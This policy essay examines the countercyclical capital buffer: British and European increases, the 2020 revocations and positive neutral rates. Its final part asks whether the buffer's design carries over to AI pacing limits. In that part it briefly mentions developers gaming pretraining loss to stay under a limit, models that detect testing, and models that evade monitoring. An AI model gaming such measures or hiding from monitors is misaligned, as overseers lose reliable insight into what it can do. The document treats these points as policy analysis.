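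If the same is true of the countercyclical buffer, banks would respond to a one-point increase by adding only about half a point of new capital. A bank that retains half a point of profit a year, as in the earlier example, could build that by the deadline. If it had no spare capital, it would need the full point, which would take two years at that rate. Strong banks therefore don't need a year's notice to comply, and a year is quite short for the weakest ones.

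Most European banks were fairly strong when they faced these increases. According to Bedayo and Galán, the average ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets in the EU rose about seven percentage points between 2008 and 2019, although higher requirements seem to explain most of this. In Britain, the major banks' main capital was about 17.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2020, more than three times its level before the financial crisis.

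Nearly all the evidence also comes from periods without a credit boom. Bedayo and Galán examined 38 decisions to raise the buffer, and in only 2 of them was the credit-to-GDP gap high enough for the Basel formula to suggest a positive rate. The mild effects in these studies may not carry over to a boom, when banks need most of their profits to keep their capital in line with their growing lending.

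### Six British increases, two of them cancelled

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee announced six increases between 2016 and 2022, each with about 12 months' notice.

| Announced | Increase | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 0% to 0.5% | March 2017 | Withdrawn in July 2016 |
| June 2017 | 0% to 0.5% | June 2018 | Took effect |
| November 2017 | 0.5% to 1% | November 2018 | Took effect |
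| December 2019 | 1% to 2% | December 2020 | Withdrawn in March 2020 |
| December 2021 | 0% to 1% | December 2022 | Took effect |
| July 2022 | 1% to 2% | July 2023 | Took effect |

Britain voted to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016, about twelve weeks after the first announcement. On 5 July the committee withdrew the increase. The binding rate stayed at zero, so banks' current requirements did not change, but they no longer had to prepare for a higher rate in March 2017.

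A year later, on 27 June 2017, the committee again announced an increase to 0.5%. *FPC's Announcement on the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2017), a note by the accounting firm Mazars, calls the increase unexpected and attributes it to the committee's worry that consumer credit was growing much faster than household incomes. The new rate became binding in June 2018, 15 months later than the committee had first planned.

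By early 2020 the rate was 1%, and banks were preparing for 2%. On 11 March the Bank of England (2020) announced that it had cut the rate to zero with immediate effect and expected to keep it there for at least 12 months. Because banks would then get the usual notice of any increase, none was expected to take effect before March 2022.

The next increase came into force in December 2022, when the Bank was forecasting a long recession. Risk.net's *BoE’s planned procyclical capital hike bewilders banks* reports that bankers and former regulators questioned the plan, because the buffer is supposed to rise when the economy is booming. Some doubted the Bank would go through with it. The committee could have cancelled the increase, as it had in 2016 and 2020, but it wanted to return to the rate of about 2% it considers normal.

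The long recession did not happen, although the economy barely grew in 2023, so this was not a severe test of raising the buffer in a downturn. It does show a problem with long notice, because the committee had to choose the rate in December 2021 without knowing what the economy would be like when it took effect a year later.

Between March 2016 and July 2023, at least one increase was pending for about 42 of the 87 months. A shock at a random moment had roughly an even chance of falling within a notice period, so the two cancellations were not extraordinary bad luck.

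Cancelling an increase is easy and can be the right decision, but it may make banks slower to prepare for later ones. If they expect authorities to cancel about a third of increases, just when capital is hardest to raise, they have less reason to build it early. The Swiss price increases do not rule this out, because they date from 2013, before any of these cancellations.

### The increases that Europe revoked in 2020

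Several other countries had increases pending when the pandemic began. The dates and rates for the euro area countries below come from the ECB's *Macroprudential policy measures* (2020).

| Country | Binding rate in March 2020 | Pending rate | Due | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0% | 0.5% | 1 July 2020 | Revoked the increase |
| France | 0.25% | 0.5% | 2 April 2020 | Revoked the increase and cut the rate to 0% |
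| Germany | 0% | 0.25% | 1 July 2020 | Revoked the increase |
| Slovakia | 1.5% | 2% | 1 August 2020 | Revoked the increase, then cut the rate to 1% |
| Britain | 1% | 2% | December 2020 | Revoked the increase and cut the rate to 0% |

Bulgaria and Denmark also revoked announced increases, according to a briefing for the European Parliament, *Public hearing with Christine Lagarde, Chair of the European Systemic Risk Board* (Grigaitė, Segall and colleagues, 2020). Luxembourg, the exception, had decided in December 2019 to raise its rate from 0.25% to 0.5% in January 2021, and as of October 2020 it still planned to do so.

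France came closest to having its increase in place. Couaillier, Idier and Scalone, economists at the Banque de France, had defended the two French steps before either took effect, arguing that other countries had raised the buffer without harm and gained room to respond to a crisis. The first step, to 0.25%, became binding in July 2019, so France had a buffer to release in 2020. The second was due only days after the authorities revoked it.

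Germany's 0.25% buffer rate appears not to have been binding yet when it was cut on 1 April 2020, though sources disagree. The *General Administrative Act governing the rate for the domestic countercyclical capital buffer* (2019), issued by the German financial supervisor BaFin, set the rate at 0.25% from 1 July 2019 but required banks to include it in their own buffer calculations only from 1 July 2020. A statement by the German Financial Stability Committee (2020) describes the cut as lowering the buffer "from 0.25% to 0%", which sounds like an ordinary release.

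The German rate therefore existed on paper for nine months, but no bank had to meet it. BaFin's *General Administrative Act regarding a decrease in the domestic countercyclical capital buffer* (2020) confirms that the rate "would only have been applicable from 1 July 2020", so Germany cancelled a future requirement rather than releasing an existing one.

### Capital that banks did not yet need

Suppose two banks each have £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a basic requirement of 7% common equity. Bank A also has a binding buffer of 1%. Bank B has no binding buffer yet, but one of 0.5% is due to take effect in July. Each bank has just enough capital to meet its current requirement, then loses £0.5 billion.

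Bank A's ratio falls from 8% to about 7.5%. When the authority releases the buffer, the requirement drops to 7%, and the bank has half a point to spare. Bank B's ratio falls from 7% to about 6.5%. Revoking the July increase leaves its requirement at 7%, so it is still half a point short and faces limits on its dividends.

The revocation helps more if Bank B had prepared early. If it had already built the extra half point, the loss would lower its ratio from 7.5% to 7%, which meets the current requirement but not the one due in July. Without new capital, it would have to shed almost £7 billion of assets to get back to 7.5% by then. Revoking the increase removes that pressure. The announcement would still have done some good, even though the requirement never took effect, because the capital the bank built early absorbed the loss.

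It is unclear how many banks were in this position in March 2020. BaFin wrote that "it can be assumed" that German banks had already built part of the capital, but gave no estimate. Bloomberg reported that the banks could release more than €5 billion that they "were in the process of building up". This figure is probably the size of the coming requirement, not the amount they had raised by then.

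Official figures can also blur the difference between announced and binding buffers. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2020) values the British release at £23 billion of capital, enough to support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. This seems to count the full 2%, although only 1% was binding. In July 2016 the Bank had valued a 0.5% buffer at £5.7 billion, which implies about £11 billion for 1% and £23 billion for 2%. Similarly, Bedayo and Galán chart the 2020 releases using rates that were "in place or already announced", so Belgium and Germany appear among the countries that released a buffer.

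Counting both announced and binding rates is reasonable for some purposes, since a bank planning its lending for the year cares about today's requirement and the one it will face in December. But only a binding requirement guarantees that the capital is there when a shock comes. Ireland and Lithuania each had a binding rate of 1% and cut it to zero at the start of April 2020. Belgium and Germany, whose increases had not yet taken effect, could only tell their banks not to prepare for them. Grigaitė and colleagues cite ECB research that found the limited build-up of releasable capital before the pandemic had "somewhat hampered" authorities' ability to respond.

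### Would shorter notice have helped?

If Belgium, France, Germany and Slovakia had given six months' notice instead of about twelve, all four increases would have been binding by March 2020. They would have added only a quarter or half a percentage point of capital in each country. This would have mattered most in Belgium and Germany, which had no binding buffer.

Swiss banks managed to meet a one-point buffer with about half a year's notice, though it applied only to mortgages. The strongest banks elsewhere could probably have done the same. A shorter period would have been hardest on banks with little spare capital, which cut their lending for a time after an increase even with the existing notice. An authority could give these banks longer, but then the weakest banks would go without the extra capital for the longest.

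Even with three months' notice, both British increases would have taken effect a few days too late. The referendum took place less than three months after the announcement of March 2016, and the committee cut the rate in March 2020, less than three months after announcing the increase to 2%. Neither shock came from a credit boom, so there is also no reason to think that the credit-to-GDP gap could have prompted the committee to start sooner.

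## Why do many authorities now hold the buffer above zero in normal times?

Many authorities now require the buffer before any warning appears. They keep it at a positive neutral rate, usually 1% or 2%, when risks look neither low nor high, and raise it further if a credit boom develops. Banks then have capital that the authority can release even if the indicator rises too late to give warning or the shock has nothing to do with credit.

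The pandemic showed how little authorities could release under the original approach. In *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, an International Monetary Fund staff paper, Miettinen and Nier (2025) count some 85 jurisdictions that had introduced rules for the buffer since 2016. Only 17 countries had a positive rate when Covid-19 struck. In the EU, the buffer amounted to 0.3% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2019, out of combined buffers of 4%. Relief measures at the start of the pandemic freed €140 billion of bank capital in the euro area, but only €12 billion came from this buffer, according to *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board.

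### How the practice spread

In 2016 the Bank of England became the first authority to announce a neutral rate above zero, which it set at 1%. It had planned to reach that rate in two steps, but withdrew the first increase after that year's referendum. Lithuania and Denmark followed in 2017, Ireland in 2018 and the Czech Republic in 2019.

These countries acted before Covid-19, in response to weaknesses in the indicator. Lithuania's central bank found that the credit-to-GDP gap conflicted with other credit indicators, and it worried about acting too late. Danish officials thought that risks appear in credit data only late in the financial cycle, and they wanted to reduce their own bias towards inaction. The Czech central bank wanted to start building the buffer early in an expansion so that it would not have to raise the rate sharply later.

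When the ECB and ESRB surveyed 30 European countries, 17 cited uncertainty about measuring risk as a reason for a neutral rate, and 17 cited the need to activate the buffer in time. Fifteen cited a more gradual build-up, and 15 cited large shocks of other kinds, such as pandemics, wars and natural disasters. Starting early is especially important because of the 12-month notice period, according to their report.

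The Basel standard does not describe a neutral rate. In its *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* (2022), the Basel Committee supported positive neutral rates as a voluntary option, but noted that some authorities do not find them appropriate for their countries. Its *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (November 2024) listed 17 jurisdictions that had such a policy or were introducing one. In January 2025, the ECB and ESRB also counted 17, all in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Thirteen countries are on both lists, so the lists cover 21 jurisdictions in total.

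| Neutral rate | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Greece, Cyprus (as a minimum) |
| 0.75% | Portugal |
| 1% | Australia, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, South Africa (proposed), Spain |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
| 2% | Britain, Iceland (as a minimum), Netherlands, Poland, Sweden |
| No fixed target, but an early start | Denmark, Norway |

The Philippines approved a framework for the buffer in May 2026. The central bank's circular, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *Framework for the Operationalization of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2026), keeps the 12 months' notice for increases and the immediate effect of cuts, and rules out using indicators as "mechanical triggers". In Britain, the buffer rate was still at its neutral setting of 2% in July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 Financial Stability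 Report* (2026).

### Which part of the protection no longer needs a signal

Suppose an authority follows the buffer guide, and it takes $L$ quarters for a reading of the gap to become a binding requirement. If $g_{t-L}$ is the guide from $L$ quarters ago, the rate in force today is $g_{t-L}$ under the original design. With a neutral rate $n$, it becomes

$$r_t=\max(n,\;g_{t-L})$$

Once banks have built the buffer up to $n$, only the part above $n$ still depends on the indicator and the notice period.

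In the British example from 2007, a total delay of six quarters would have left a rate of 1.31% in force when the crisis began. A neutral rate of 2% would have raised that to 2%, leaving banks with only half a percentage point less protection than they would have had without the delay. A neutral rate of 1% would have made no difference, because the rate in force was already higher. With a delay of eight quarters, a neutral rate of 1% would have raised the rate in force from 0.75% to 1%.

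When the pandemic hit, by contrast, the credit-to-GDP gap was negative in many countries, so the buffer guide was zero and the neutral rate would have been the whole buffer. A neutral rate of 1% is therefore mainly insurance against shocks that cannot be predicted from credit data. Making up for slow reactions to a boom like Britain's would take a higher rate.

Banks also have less capital to build during the notice period if the neutral rate is above zero. If a bank's assets stay level and its retained profits add half a percentage point to its capital ratio each year, it needs five years to build the buffer from zero to 2.5%, but only one year to build it from 2%.

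The buffer may still be too small for a severe crisis. Bank of England analysis cited by the Basel Committee suggests that British banks would have needed a rate of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. A neutral rate of 2% would have covered 40% to 57% of that.

### How authorities choose the rate

Authorities that set a neutral rate usually consider how much banks might lose, which the buffer guide does not include. Some set the rate as a fraction of the capital banks would need when risks are high. Others start from the losses banks would face in a milder downturn.

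The Dutch central bank set its 2% buffer rate in proportion to banks' peak accumulated losses. A bank's peak accumulated loss is its largest net loss over any stretch of consecutive quarters. If a bank loses 3, earns 1, loses 4 and then earns 2, its peak accumulated loss is 6, from the first three quarters. For Dutch banks between 2007 and 2016, the figure was €12 billion. The central bank also wanted a buffer big enough to release in parts.

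Spain's central bank ran simulated domestic and foreign shocks through a stress test to see how much capital banks would use up. It based its 1% rate on the mild shocks. It follows 16 main indicators, including growth, unemployment, credit and bank profits, to decide whether risk is at the standard level at which the rate applies.

The ECB has been developing two further methods. One simulates recessions at different levels of financial risk. A recession at median risk does only about half as much damage to GDP as one at high risk, so if the high-risk recession calls for a buffer of 2.5%, the neutral rate is about 1.3%. Because the 2.5% is an assumption, the method is more reliable for the ratio between the two rates than for the amount of capital.

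The other method uses data on 318 euro area banks from 2005 to 2019 and isolates the losses that its economic and banking variables do not explain. A buffer of 1% would cover these losses in all but the worst quarter of outcomes, and one of 1.5% in all but the worst tenth. The choice between them depends on how much risk an authority will accept, which a model cannot determine. This may be one reason why Britain has a rate of 2% and Spain 1%, although both use stress tests.

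### Rebuilding the buffer after a release

A positive neutral rate protects banks against the first shock. After a full release, the requirement is back at zero, and authorities must again give notice before raising it.

After a release, authorities rebuild the buffer slowly so that banks will use the freed capital. Most countries in the European survey use a one-year reference period during which they expect no increase, but only two treat the period as fixed. Poland plans to wait at least two years before the neutral rate applies again, including at least one year's notice. The Dutch central bank would normally return to 2% in annual steps of one percentage point. Before raising the buffer, Swedish officials want to see a clear economic recovery and banks that can meet a higher requirement without harmful side effects.

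This leaves authorities with no buffer to release if a second severe shock comes before they rebuild it. The British rate was zero for about 33 months, from March 2020 until December 2022, and the Danish rate was zero for about 30. The feared loan losses did not occur, and Denmark then rebuilt its buffer quickly, raising the rate from zero to 2.5% between September 2022 and March 2023.

An authority can release only part of the buffer and keep the rest for later. In 2020 the Czech central bank cut its rate in steps to 0.5%, because it expected banks' spare capital to cover their losses. Hong Kong halved its 1% rate in October 2024 to help banks support the economy, which took the rate below its neutral level even though there was no banking crisis.

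### Does releasing capital keep banks lending?

The Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) compared banks by their headroom, the capital they held above all requirements and buffers. Much as the Committee's 2022 evaluation did, it found that banks with less headroom tended to lend less and that buffer releases seemed to support lending, though government help made the effect harder to isolate. Most banks stayed well above their requirements, so the pandemic hardly tested whether they would use their buffers.

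How authorities release the capital also seems to matter. *How to release capital requirements during a pandemic?* (Couaillier, Reghezza, Rodriguez d'Acri and Scopelliti, 2022) uses supervisory data and loan records to compare kinds of relief for euro area banks. Relief supported lending when it came through established procedures with long release periods. Discretionary relief had limited success, possibly because banks did not know when they would have to rebuild the capital. This favours a buffer with published rules for release and rebuilding over concessions that supervisors improvise in a crisis.

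*Macroprudential Policy and Downside Risk* (Czofa, Szendrei and Varga, 2026) estimated economy-wide effects using Hungarian data. Its model predicts GDP growth, new bank lending and other variables from their own past values. The model has one set of coefficients for normal times and another for periods of financial stress, identified with an index built from 19 financial market series. In periods of stress, a release of regulatory capital raised GDP growth by one standard deviation at the peak, and the effect lasted about 20 months. In normal times, building up capital had a negligible economic cost.

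A standing buffer depends on this asymmetry, which held up under a different sample period and a different definition of credit. But the model estimates the effects of changes in regulatory capital, on the assumption that a reduction under stress is equivalent to releasing the buffer. The estimated effect on lending was also less robust than the effect on GDP, although a release should help mainly through lending. The study is therefore better evidence that building capital in calm years does little harm to the economy than it is for any particular account of how a release works.

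### What a standing buffer costs

The obvious objection is that banks now bear the cost of the buffer in most years, not only during booms. Under the Swiss mortgage study's assumptions, a 2% buffer adds about 8 basis points to the cost of a mortgage, or about 800 francs a year on a loan of a million francs. The amount is small, but it applies to nearly all lending.

Authorities often reply that a neutral rate need not raise the peak requirement. If they would have required 2.5% at the height of a boom anyway, they now start building up to it earlier. Most countries in the European survey, including Lithuania, Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands, Estonia and Latvia, expect their peak not to rise. But the Basel Committee reports that some jurisdictions add the neutral rate to the buffer for credit booms, which does raise the peak.

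Holding the buffer above zero in normal times raises its average level over the cycle, even where the peak stays the same. For example, a 20-year cycle might have three years at zero after a crisis, four boom years at 2.5%, and 13 ordinary years in which the buffer is now positive instead of zero.

| Neutral rate | Peak rate | Average over the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 1.15% |
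| 2% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

The reply about the peak therefore does not answer the objection about permanent cost. A better answer is that the cost is low if banks can build the buffer gradually from profits. Miettinen and Nier conclude this from a review of the research, and the Hungarian estimates are consistent with it. The European authorities' own evidence is thinner, because only seven of the seventeen that had weighed the costs and benefits had used a model.

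Another answer is to lower a different requirement at the same time. When the Bank of England raised its neutral rate from 1% to 2%, it offset half of the increase by reducing bank-specific minimum requirements and the other half by reducing requirements for debt and capital that can absorb losses if a bank fails. Estonia's neutral rate replaced a 1% buffer of another kind, and the Netherlands did something similar for its three largest banks. The Philippine central bank is lowering the minimum ratio for common equity and describes its reform as a reallocation of capital. In these cases total requirements rise little or not at all, and more of the banks' capital becomes releasable. But in 14 of the 17 European countries, the neutral rate increased total requirements when it was introduced.

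The British offset also had a flaw, because the Bank of England adjusted the risk-weighted minimums but not the leverage requirement that large banks must also meet. That requirement compares capital with total exposures, ignoring risk weights, and includes a buffer set at 35% of the countercyclical rate. An extra point on the neutral rate therefore added 0.35 points to the leverage requirement for a purely domestic lender. If that lender's assets have an average risk weight of 20%, the same extra point is worth only 0.2% of its assets under the risk-weighted rules. This hurt banks with many low-risk loans, such as mortgages. *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), published by the Bank in July, calls this an unintended consequence and says the Bank plans to consult on removing the countercyclical part of the leverage requirement.

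An earlier edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* gives a further reason to accept the cost. When the Bank first chose a benchmark for total capital, it assumed that it would use the buffer actively, and it would otherwise have judged a materially higher level appropriate. In Britain, at least, the alternative to the buffer might have been more capital that regulators could not release.

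### A cyclical tool that is nearly always on

Legislators created the buffer to deal with excessive credit growth, and some authorities doubt that the law lets them use it without such growth. Seven European countries without a neutral rate see legal uncertainty as an obstacle. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 so that excessive credit growth was no longer a precondition. Spain's central bank kept within the existing rules by referring to a "standard" level of cyclical risk instead of "normal times", so that there is always some risk to justify the buffer.

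Authorities with a neutral rate say they are only activating the same buffer earlier. This is true when a boom is beginning, but Poland expects risks to be at the standard level during most of the cycle. A requirement that applies in most years and drops to zero in a crisis is closer to a permanent buffer that authorities can release.

Italy's central bank uses a separate tool to prepare for shocks from outside the financial cycle: the systemic risk buffer, an EU requirement for risks that other buffers do not cover. It chose this buffer partly because banks can build it on a more flexible schedule than the usual 12 months' notice. Estonia and Ireland chose the countercyclical buffer for the same purpose because they found it simpler to rely on one instrument.

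The opinion piece in *American Banker* claimed that the countercyclical buffer cannot work because any increase alarms the markets, which would be a reason to abolish it. A neutral rate weakens this objection, since investors learn little about new dangers from a scheduled return to 2%. But it also makes the indicator less important. If authorities seldom go above the neutral rate, a fixed buffer that they release in a crisis would do almost the same job with much less analysis. Miettinen and Nier suggest this design for countries that lack the data or staff to manage a changing rate. The British estimate of 3.5% to 5% for 2007 is the best argument against adopting it everywhere, because a fixed buffer sized for ordinary years would have been too small for that boom.

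Current reform plans would merge the buffer with others and let authorities keep the power to release it. The ECB's *Governing Council proposes simplification of EU banking rules* (December 2025) endorses reducing the number of capital requirements. The ECB's slides show the countercyclical and systemic risk buffers combined into one releasable buffer, alongside a second buffer that authorities could not release. Zawya's *ECB proposes simpler bank capital rules* reports that the plan needs the European Commission's approval and aims to reduce the number of requirements, not their level. In July 2026, the Bank of England set a more ambitious goal of working with other countries towards a single buffer that authorities can release under stress and that banks can use without automatic limits on their dividends.

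## Which features of the buffer carry over to AI, and which do not?

The buffer's procedure carries over to AI better than its formula does. A government could publish an indicator of AI progress, let an authority decide how to respond and explain its decision, and require safeguards before they are needed. But the Basel formula was fitted to dozens of past crises, and AI has no comparable record of disasters. The buffer also relies on capital, which banks know how to raise and can use up in an emergency, and few AI safeguards work that way.

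### Mehta's translation of the buffer

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) translates the buffer to AI most directly. It looks for AI counterparts to six parts of bank regulation, finds no existing one for the countercyclical buffer, and proposes one. The proposed buffer would apply to AI systems that developers use internally for research and testing, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

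The starting point is a measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do, called effective compute-at-risk:

$$\text{ECAR}=C\times A\times R$$

Here $C$ is the effective computing power used to train the model, $A$ is its autonomy and $R$ is its reach into other systems. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A powerful model with no access to other systems would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum reach for models above a capability threshold.

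The Capability Surge Index is the recent rate of change of this measure across the most important developers combined. Two faster inputs supplement it: how fast scores on standard tests of AI agents are rising, and whether any model has crossed a danger level declared in advance. Mehta gives the index the role that the credit-to-GDP gap has under guided discretion. A coordinating body would have to respond publicly to the index but could still set the requirements it thought right. It would tighten controls in a surge, for example by isolating models from networks, slowing deployment or demanding more independent tests, and relax them in calmer periods.

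Mehta concedes that the index cannot distinguish real acceleration from competitive racing or the spread of ideas, and replies that the gap cannot distinguish a dangerous credit boom from harmless financial development either. That is true, but researchers have measured how often the gap is wrong, and nobody has done the same for the index.

The design sets basic requirements using trailing measures over a window of weeks to a few quarters, and tightens controls immediately if a model crosses a declared danger level. The immediate tightening protects against sudden jumps, but the developer then needs to have safeguards ready or stop using the model. Basel has no equivalent, apart from a supervisor's power to shorten the notice period.

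Mehta's way of scaling autonomy and reach can hide growth across the whole sector. An autonomy score of 1 means the most autonomous system seen so far, and the scale moves when someone builds a more autonomous one. Suppose three developers' models score 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and all three become twice as autonomous within a year. Their scores stay the same, so if compute and reach haven't changed, the main part of the index shows no surge. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate for a measure of the whole sector, and the faster inputs might catch what it misses. The Basel trend has a milder version of this fault, since a credit boom raises the benchmark it is measured against.

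The index is also a rate of change, while the gap compares levels, which are steadier. A growth rate falls to zero when progress pauses, no matter how dangerous the existing models are.

The aims also differ. Slowing credit growth is only a side benefit of the bank buffer, but Mehta wants the AI controls to dampen racing between developers. By that standard, an AI buffer that did nothing to slow a race would partly fail.

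The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments, but Mehta suggests testing it in exercises where teams act out incidents, such as an insider stealing a model, and measuring how fast people respond. The paper also lists ways in which AI differs from banking. Capability does not appear on an auditable balance sheet. No market continuously reprices the risk of dealing with a particular developer. AI capabilities change within weeks or quarters, leaving less time for judgement than a credit cycle does. Central banks can lend to banks when buffers fail, but nothing similar exists for a misaligned system that has spread.

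Mehta also raises a tougher objection, that the framework borrows the ratios and tiers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work, and so gives false assurance. Mehta replies that a pilot would calibrate the measures and could prove them wrong. That is a good reason to run the pilot, but not to rely on the numbers before then.

The table compares the buffer's features with their nearest AI equivalents.

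| Feature | In banking | Nearest equivalent in AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Credit-to-GDP gap, tested on dozens of crises | Perplexity, capability scores, Mehta's index | The form does, the calibration does not |
| Data | Mostly official statistics | Measurements inside companies | Only with disclosure or outside auditors |
| Guided discretion | An authority decides and explains | Developers often decide and explain for themselves | Yes, if an outside body decides |
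| Required safeguard | Capital, which banks can raise at a price | Security and monitoring, some of it not yet possible | For safeguards that already exist |
| Reciprocity | Home supervisors apply the foreign rate | Promises that depend on what competitors do | Weakly |
| Notice | Up to 12 months, and existing loans count | Depends on whether existing models count | For safeguards, but not for caps on capability |
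| Release | Immediate, so that capital can absorb losses | Mostly none | To correct a false alarm, and for emergency reserves |

### An indicator without a history

Drehmann and colleagues could compare the credit-to-GDP gap with other indicators across 49 banking crises. There is no such list of AI catastrophes to test an indicator on, so nobody can say how many it would have predicted or how many false alarms it would have raised. In late 2026, two leading developers argued publicly about one of the better candidate indicators.

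Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

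where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is $e^L$. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using this measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own loss figures on 22 November to start the process. He expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to commit to "common limits" that they will not cross until they have reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg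 Brockman made a similar case on 30 November. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI's limits are a stricter trigger than the buffer. When the gap reaches 10, banks need more capital but may go on lending, whereas a developer that reached one of the limits would have to stop there until the milestone was met.

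The proposed window is also supported by much less evidence than the Basel thresholds of 2 and 10. It is an extrapolation from one company's recent models, and the prediction is only that something important will happen, with no detail about what. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

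Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

A limit on loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to the idea of an AI speed limit. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

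OpenAI's history suggests how long such a trigger could go without activating. Mowshowitz notes that the company's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its models advanced through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining might miss this kind of progress. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining improved quickly again. An indicator that tracked only pretraining, or only what comes after it, would have missed a large part of the progress in one of these periods, much as the credit-to-GDP gap missed German banks' losses on foreign assets.

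The next drawback Kaplan lists is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay within the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model could probably manage without the letter Z, but if it gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but there may be subtler ones, and it can be unclear what counts as cheating because a company might have a good technical reason to change its training objective.

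Banks have similarly gamed risk weights by choosing favourable assumptions in their own models. Mehta describes one of Basel's responses, a floor that stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. The AI equivalent would be a standard test that outsiders run alongside the developer's own figures.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Bank regulators also know the problem of a limit on one activity pushing firms towards another. The Swiss buffer covered only mortgages, and banks' commercial lending grew faster.

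Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 170 for each. If one company splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 340, their losses are 0.68 and 0.50, and only the second appears to be far past Pachocki's window. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.17 for both. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts, so this problem seems much easier to fix than the lack of past cases. Bank regulators have also had to choose between definitions, two of which gave very different gaps for the Netherlands before 2008.

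Kaplan would add measures of how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance. These additions would make the indicator more complete, but they still wouldn't supply a record of past crises. Any measurement that depends on a model's behaviour is also less reliable if the model recognises when it is being tested.

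Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on perplexity. They are not very worried that nobody knows which value is dangerous, because they think developers should slow down now. If they are right, the exact threshold hardly matters. But then the decision to slow down rests on their assessment of present risk, and the indicator is mainly useful for checking whether developers keep their commitments.

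### Who can see the data?

Anyone can recalculate the credit-to-GDP gap from published statistics, which is how outside economists found its weaknesses. A few companies hold most of the equivalent AI data.

Even outsiders with unusual access cannot always show their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up research at the company. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust that METR interpreted the evidence well, as well as that it had enough access.

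Developers have begun to publish more. Besides the two loss curves, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations check these figures from inside the company. It also expects that the figures would change if developers agreed to slow down together. That would be a sign of success, but it would make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

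AI companies have a good reason for confidentiality, since a detailed account of how one company is making faster progress could help its competitors do the same. A public trigger may therefore need a figure that outsiders can verify but that reveals little about methods. Loss is a reasonable candidate by that standard. Pachocki published it even though he acknowledged that doing so gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

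### Discretion without a separate regulator

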